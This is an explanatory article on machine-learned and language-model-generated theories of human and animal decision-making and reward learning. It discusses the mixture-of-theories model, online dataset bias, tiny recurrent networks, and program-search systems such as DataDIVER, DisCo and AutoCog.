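The new finding is that the value of one gamble depends on the other. The team returned to multiplying a payoff's worth by a probability's weight, but let each of these depend on different parts of the problem. Letting a payoff's worth depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble barely improved predictions. Letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles improved them a lot, and adding the probabilities improved them slightly more. So people seem to choose roughly as the classic theories describe,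 except that the worth of $10 changes with what else is on offer. Existing theories with this general kind of effect had predicted no better than prospect theory.

To turn this into a simpler model, the team looked for the problems where expected utility theory and the best network differed most, much as in regret minimisation. In many of these problems, one gamble was worse than the other in every respect, and others set likely losses against high uncertainty. The resulting "mixture of theories" has two payoff curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses extra weight, and two ways of weighting probabilities. It blends each pair in proportions that depend on the problem.

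Suppose the first payoff curve counts a $10 loss as −10 and the second counts it as −20. If the model weights the first curve at 80 per cent and the second at 20 per cent for one problem, the loss is worth −12. If it weights them at 30 and 70 per cent for another, the same loss is worth −17. The model correctly predicted 84.15 per cent of people's preferences, close to the unrestricted network's 84.81, and needed less data.

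Anyone can understand the model's four curves, but the proportions come from two further networks that take both gambles as input. The researchers could describe these networks only from the outside. They reported that the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which payoff curve the model would use. A psychologist can therefore state what the strategies are, but can say only roughly when people use each one.

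*Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes the result as a new theory in which people's strategies are a mixture of previously proposed theories. That seems fair. The network provided evidence that context matters and showed where the old theory failed, but the idea of switching between strategies came from the researchers, who note that it resembles existing "dual process" theories. They repeated their main findings on 1,000 problems with new participants, so the evidence for the context effect is stronger than a good fit to one dataset would be.

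### People who may have been guessing

The new participants were also recruited online, and people may behave differently in a laboratory. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared the full online dataset of more than 13,000 problems with an earlier laboratory dataset. A network trained on the laboratory data had an average squared error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems but 0.0277 on online ones. Networks trained on the much larger online dataset also did worse on the laboratory problems than on new online ones.

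The datasets differed most where one gamble was clearly better. A 90 per cent chance of $10, for example, "dominates" an 80 per cent chance of $10, because nobody who wants money has a reason to prefer the second. In nearly all the laboratory problems of this kind, people chose the better gamble 84 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 62 to 97 per cent online.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that online participants were simply less careful than laboratory participants. They took the network trained on laboratory data and assumed that some online participants guess, while the rest choose as laboratory participants do but less consistently. The best fit had 27.6 per cent of people guessing and multiplied everyone else's log-odds by 0.62. If 95 per cent of laboratory participants would pick the better gamble, shrinking the log-odds lowers the figure to 86 per cent, and including the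 guessers lowers it to 76 per cent. Adding only these two numbers to the network cut its error on new online problems from 0.0277 to 0.0153.

This is a particular problem for one part of the mixture model. When one gamble dominates the other, the model replaces its curves with a fixed probability that people choose the worse gamble. That probability may partly reflect how many online workers were paying attention. Carelessness less obviously explains the finding that payoffs affect each other's worth, but Thomas and colleagues did not run the mixture model on the laboratory data, and they list whether it generalises as an open question. They also doubt that the laboratory is a perfect standard, since students there often fail attention checks too.

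### Networks small enough to draw

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, relied on small size to keep their models readable. They decided almost nothing in advance about what the parts would mean, whereas most parts of the mixture model had meanings chosen beforehand. They trained recurrent networks, often with only one to four units, to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. They compared these networks with more than 30 standard models on the animal tasks and more than ten on the human tasks.

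In one task, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One is rewarded 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, until the probabilities swap without warning. A one-unit network must summarise past trials in a single number. Two-unit networks predicted the monkeys' choices best, and larger networks did no better. This suggests that a monkey's behaviour in this task depends on only one or two quantities that change from trial to trial.

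The tiny networks beat every standard model with the same number of changing quantities, for both animals and people. They had an advantage, though, because a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable numbers, while the standard models had two to ten. The researchers guarded against overfitting by testing on held-out trials. They also trained networks on choices generated by known models, and the networks predicted about as well as the model that produced the data, but no better.

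To read a network, the researchers first express its preference as log-odds:

*L* = ln [P(option 1) / P(option 2)]

A positive *L* means a preference for option 1, and zero means indifference. They then plot how much *L* changes after each possible event against its value before the event. Different learning strategies produce different plots.

When a monkey strongly prefers option 1 but tries option 2 and gets a reward, a standard learning model predicts a large change in preference because the reward is surprising. An ideal statistician who was confident that option 1 was better would attribute one reward to luck and hardly change preference. After repeated failures of option 1, the learning model moves towards indifference, whereas the statistician counts each failure as evidence for option 2 and ends up preferring it. On both tests, the networks trained on a monkey's choices looked more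 like the learning model. Unlike any of the standard models, they also learned at a speed that depended on how strong the preference already was.

The most useful discovery came from a network with two units, one for the value of each option. After a choice without a reward, standard models lower the value of the chosen option towards zero. In the network, it moved towards the value of the other option instead. Suppose the options are worth 0.8 and 0.5, and the animal chooses the better one but gets no reward. If the value of that option moves halfway to zero, it falls to 0.4 and the animal now prefers the other option, but if it moves halfway to the other option's value, it falls only to 0.65 and the preference stays the same. Under the second rule, unrewarded choices weaken an animal's preference but never reverse it on their own.

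When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a standard learning model, it beat versions with the usual forgetting and nearly matched the two-unit network. The network supplied an idea that works without it. But the test used the same two monkeys' data that had suggested the rule, and the team ran no new experiments, relying entirely on previously published data. They also say that several of their discoveries reflect principles psychologists already knew, such as learning rates that adapt and a bias towards one side.

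The method is harder to use on people, who interest most psychologists more than monkeys do, and the resulting networks are harder to read. The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from one individual to outperform the standard models, but the human participants had completed only 150 to 200 each. The team therefore trained a large "teacher" network on data from all the participants, then trained a small "student" network to copy its predictions for one person. This worked, but the best students had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot in this way. The researchers had to summarise smaller student networks with linear regressions, which approximate what each network does.

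### Programs that compete with networks

Psychologists often write their models as computer code, and language models are now good at writing code. An early system, CogFunSearch, had a language model repeatedly modify a program and kept the versions that best predicted behaviour. Another, GeCCo, gave a language model a description of the task and asked it to write a cognitive model. Oh and Gobet report that GeCCo's models matched or exceeded Centaur and the best hand-written models.

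DataDIVER, a system that Google DeepMind and academic collaborators described in May 2026, is also meant to match recurrent networks trained on the same data. The programs it finds take in the latest choice and reward, update a memory, and output the probability of each possible next choice. Some adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate, can differ between individuals. The system first searches only for programs that predict well, then searches again for simpler ones that don't lose too much accuracy.

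*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* tests DataDIVER on five datasets from people, monkeys, fruit flies and two groups of rats, all learning which choices brought rewards. The researchers left half of the participants or animals in each dataset out of the program search and used them to score the resulting programs. On average, the best-fitting programs differed from the recurrent networks by only 0.05 percentage points in the typical probability they gave to the actual choices. The programs did better on three datasets but 0.9 points worse on the human one. Of 58 programs from both searches, 54 significantly beat the best hand-written model for their dataset.

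These results show that a program made of ordinary steps can capture nearly all of the networks' advantage over hand-written models. But the best-fitting programs were long and repetitive, and hardly easier to understand than a network.

### The cost of a shorter program

DataDIVER measures complexity with Halstead effort, a software engineering measure of how hard a program is for a person to understand. It depends on the number of different operators (η₁), such as + and =; the number of different operands (η₂), meaning variables and constants; and the total uses of operators (*N*₁) and operands (*N*₂).

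volume = (*N*₁ + *N*₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)

difficulty = (η₁ / 2) × (*N*₂ / η₂)

effort = volume × difficulty

The standard learning rule *q* = *q* + *a* × (*r* − *q*) moves a stored value *q* part of the way towards the latest reward *r*. Not counting the brackets, the rule has four operators, each used once, and three operands, used five times in total. Its volume is 9 × log₂ 7 = 25.3 and its difficulty is 2 × 5/3 = 3.3, so its effort, the product of the two, is about 84. The rule *q* = *r*, which replaces the old value with the latest reward, has an effort of 2.4.

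The second search minimises complexity but rejects any program whose accuracy falls below a floor. If the hand-written model gives people's choices a typical probability of 50 per cent and the best program gives them 56 per cent, a floor that preserves half the improvement is 53 per cent. The researchers used three floors:

| Programs | Improvement they had to keep (%) | Effort, compared with best-fitting programs (%) | Could the researchers understand them? |
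|---|---|---|---|
| High floor | 90 | 30 | Often not fully |
| Medium floor | 75 | 14 | Yes, with moderate effort |
| Low floor | 50 | 9.8 | Readily |

The low-floor programs were simpler than the hand-written models, with 59 per cent of their effort on average. So the hand-written models could have been both more accurate and simpler. But the last part of the improvement in accuracy required more complex programs, so a psychologist who wants to understand every line of a program has to give up perhaps a quarter to a half of the improvement over the hand-written models.

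Halstead effort also doesn't measure whether names are meaningful. Renaming *q* "banana" makes a program harder to follow but leaves the score unchanged, so the team had another language model rewrite the simplified programs with clear names and comments, and checked that they still produced the same outputs. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) give a more general warning, distinguishing models with few meaningful parts from models that can fit few patterns. Ji-An's tiny networks are simple in the first sense but can fit many patterns, and Dubova and colleagues note that even two-neuron networks can behave in ways that take intensive study to understand.

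They also warn that a model can be easy to understand but wrong because it leaves something out. In one example, Lego sets for older children look more expensive, cheaper or no different, depending on whether the model accounts for the number and weight of the pieces. A short program might mislead psychologists in the same way if the accuracy it lacks comes from an omitted process that interacts with the ones it kept. One sensible precaution is to read several programs with different floors, as the DataDIVER team did. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) treats the simplest programs that still fit well as hypotheses about how players decide in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

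A search that rewards only prediction may also find code that uses the outcome of a trial to "predict" the choice that led to it. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a system, DisCo, that checks for this by altering later data and rejecting any program whose earlier predictions change. DisCo also removes redundant parameters. If a model uses two parameters only by multiplying them together, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 give identical predictions, so neither parameter alone can measure anything about a person. DisCo scores its models by the Bayesian information criterion, which works like AIC but, for 100 choices, adds a penalty of 4.6 points per parameter instead of 2.

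### Rewards that overwrite each other

In DataDIVER's human dataset, people repeatedly pressed one of four keys and earned between 1 and 100 points each time. By automatically deleting or simplifying one operation at a time, the researchers found that the programs worked with just a simple rule, *q* = *r*, in which the latest reward replaces the pressed key's previous value. The values of the other three keys drift slowly towards the average of recent rewards. The programs had first seemed to use the standard rule, in which each reward moves a key's value only part of the way towards that reward.

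Together, these rules make the odd prediction that a good reward two presses ago makes leaving the key that gave it more attractive. Suppose somebody presses the same key twice and earns 80 points, then 50. Under the standard rule, with a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of one half, the key is now worth 57.5. It would be worth only 47.5 if the first reward had been 40, so the higher first reward makes staying more attractive. Under the overwriting rule, the key is worth 50 in both cases. But the 80 has raised the recent average, and with it the values of the other keys, so it makes leaving more attractive.

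The researchers then used the same data to measure how the reward from each of the last ten presses affected people's tendency to press the same key again. The latest reward encouraged people to stay, while the nine before it encouraged them to switch. The programs implied this effect of the earlier rewards, but the hand-written model did not.

Two of the programs also reset the habit of pressing a key to zero after a single press of another key. This implies that people are less likely to return to a key after a very long run than after a moderate one. The data matched this, as the chance of returning rose with the length of the run up to about five presses and then fell.

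The search rewarded programs for predicting choices, not for reproducing these two patterns, so finding them was a real check. But the patterns were in the same dataset that the programs came from, and a program that fits a dataset closely is likely to reproduce many of its features. The explanation is also less certain than the pattern. People might leave because 50 points is disappointing after 80, which would involve how they judge a reward rather than what they remember. For a similar task with four options, Ji-An and colleagues found that a reward sometimes lowered the values of the options a person had not chosen, which is hard to reconcile with DataDIVER's rule. A new experiment that set the sequence of rewards in advance could test these accounts against each other.

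Earlier analyses of this dataset had already suggested the main idea, that people rely more on quickly memorising rewards than on gradual learning. DataDIVER added a specific version of it, with consequences the researchers could look for. The ideas came from programs written by a language model, a very different kind of network trained on text, and the recurrent networks served only as a benchmark.

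*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives a network's internal activity a larger role by using it to help form hypotheses. A language model simulates people's behaviour in the two-step task, a second system uses patterns in the language model's activity to suggest changes to a standard cognitive model, and a third writes the changes as code. However, the researchers again judged the resulting models by how well they fitted data from earlier experiments.

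### Old words and new theories

DataDIVER's programs are readable partly because they use terms psychologists know, such as "learning rate" and "perseveration". DataDIVER also prompts the language model for an idea that is missing from the current programs but "commonly used in the literature". A critic could object that such a search will only produce variants of existing theories. If people learn in a way that psychologists have no concept for, the language model's training data doesn't describe it, so the model is unlikely to propose it.

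DataDIVER's results on monkey data fit this objection fairly well. Most earlier models treat a new picture as if it came with a bonus reward, so novelty and reward share one value. In eight of nine simplified programs, novelty had a separate value that faded at its own rate, and this better predicted how eagerly the monkeys tried new pictures. The result challenges the leading models, but other researchers had already proposed that novelty and reward work separately, so the search helped to decide between existing ideas.

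Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that starting a search from an established model can lead to a worse final model. On a learning task, the best hand-written model scored 76.1, where lower is better. DisCo reached 74.5 when it started from that model and 70.6 when it started from a null model. The same thing happened on a memory task. On a planning task, however, starting from an established model gave much better results than starting from nothing.

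AutoCog, the system in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, provides a more direct test. Its developers simulated participants who followed strategies that psychologists would not propose, such as always trusting the least reliable expert. AutoCog worked out several of them within five rounds of experiments. Two others, including going against the majority of experts, took 20 rounds, and even then the paper describes AutoCog's theories only as behaving similarly. A language model's biases can therefore slow a search without fully determining its result.

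AutoCog's hypotheses were also tested on new data, unlike those from the studies of tiny networks and DataDIVER. In its experiments, people choose between products that several experts have rated. One hypothesis it generated was that an extra point matters more when a rating is low. Suppose four equally reliable experts give one product ratings of 1, 4, 2 and 2, and another 0, 5, 2 and 2. Both totals are 9, but if people respond to something like the square root of each rating, the first product scores higher, 5.8 to 5.1. In a preregistered study with new participants, people chose the product whose advantage was in the low ratings 58 per cent of the time.

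A second prediction was that the same difference between products should matter less when all the ratings are higher. The effect was small, at 77.4 per cent against 74.5, and only just significant on a one-sided test. The developers say the theory "echoes" prospect theory, in which people also become less sensitive as amounts grow. The idea is again an old one, but this variant can still count as a discovery, because nobody had reported it for expert ratings and it correctly predicted what new people would do.

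Agreement between searches is harder to interpret. For products that experts either approve or reject, AutoCog found much the same model as GeCCo and as Binz's team had with Centaur, in which people give reliable experts extra weight and individuals differ in how much. The agreement is encouraging, but all three efforts used language models at some stage, and those models were probably trained on much of the same psychology.

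The objection is stronger for general theories than for models of single tasks. DataDIVER produced quite different programs for its five datasets, although hand-written models of such tasks tend to look alike. The researchers suggest that people, rats and flies may really use different procedures. They found only two broad themes: the programs often tracked additional quantities and often transformed these quantities before making a choice. Someone would still have to explain why one species or task calls for a particular procedure.

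Researchers can measure how much human behaviour a familiar vocabulary can describe. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied mistakes on puzzles in which people work out a hidden rule for transforming coloured grids. For each mistake, a language model made a few changes to a program for the correct rule, written in a fixed programming language, and the researchers kept only the changed programs that produced exactly the same wrong answer. These programs reproduced 49 per cent of the mistakes and were often simpler than the correct one, which suggests that people settle for simpler rules. The remaining mistakes may include slips, rules more than a few changes away from the correct one, and ideas that the programming language can't easily express.
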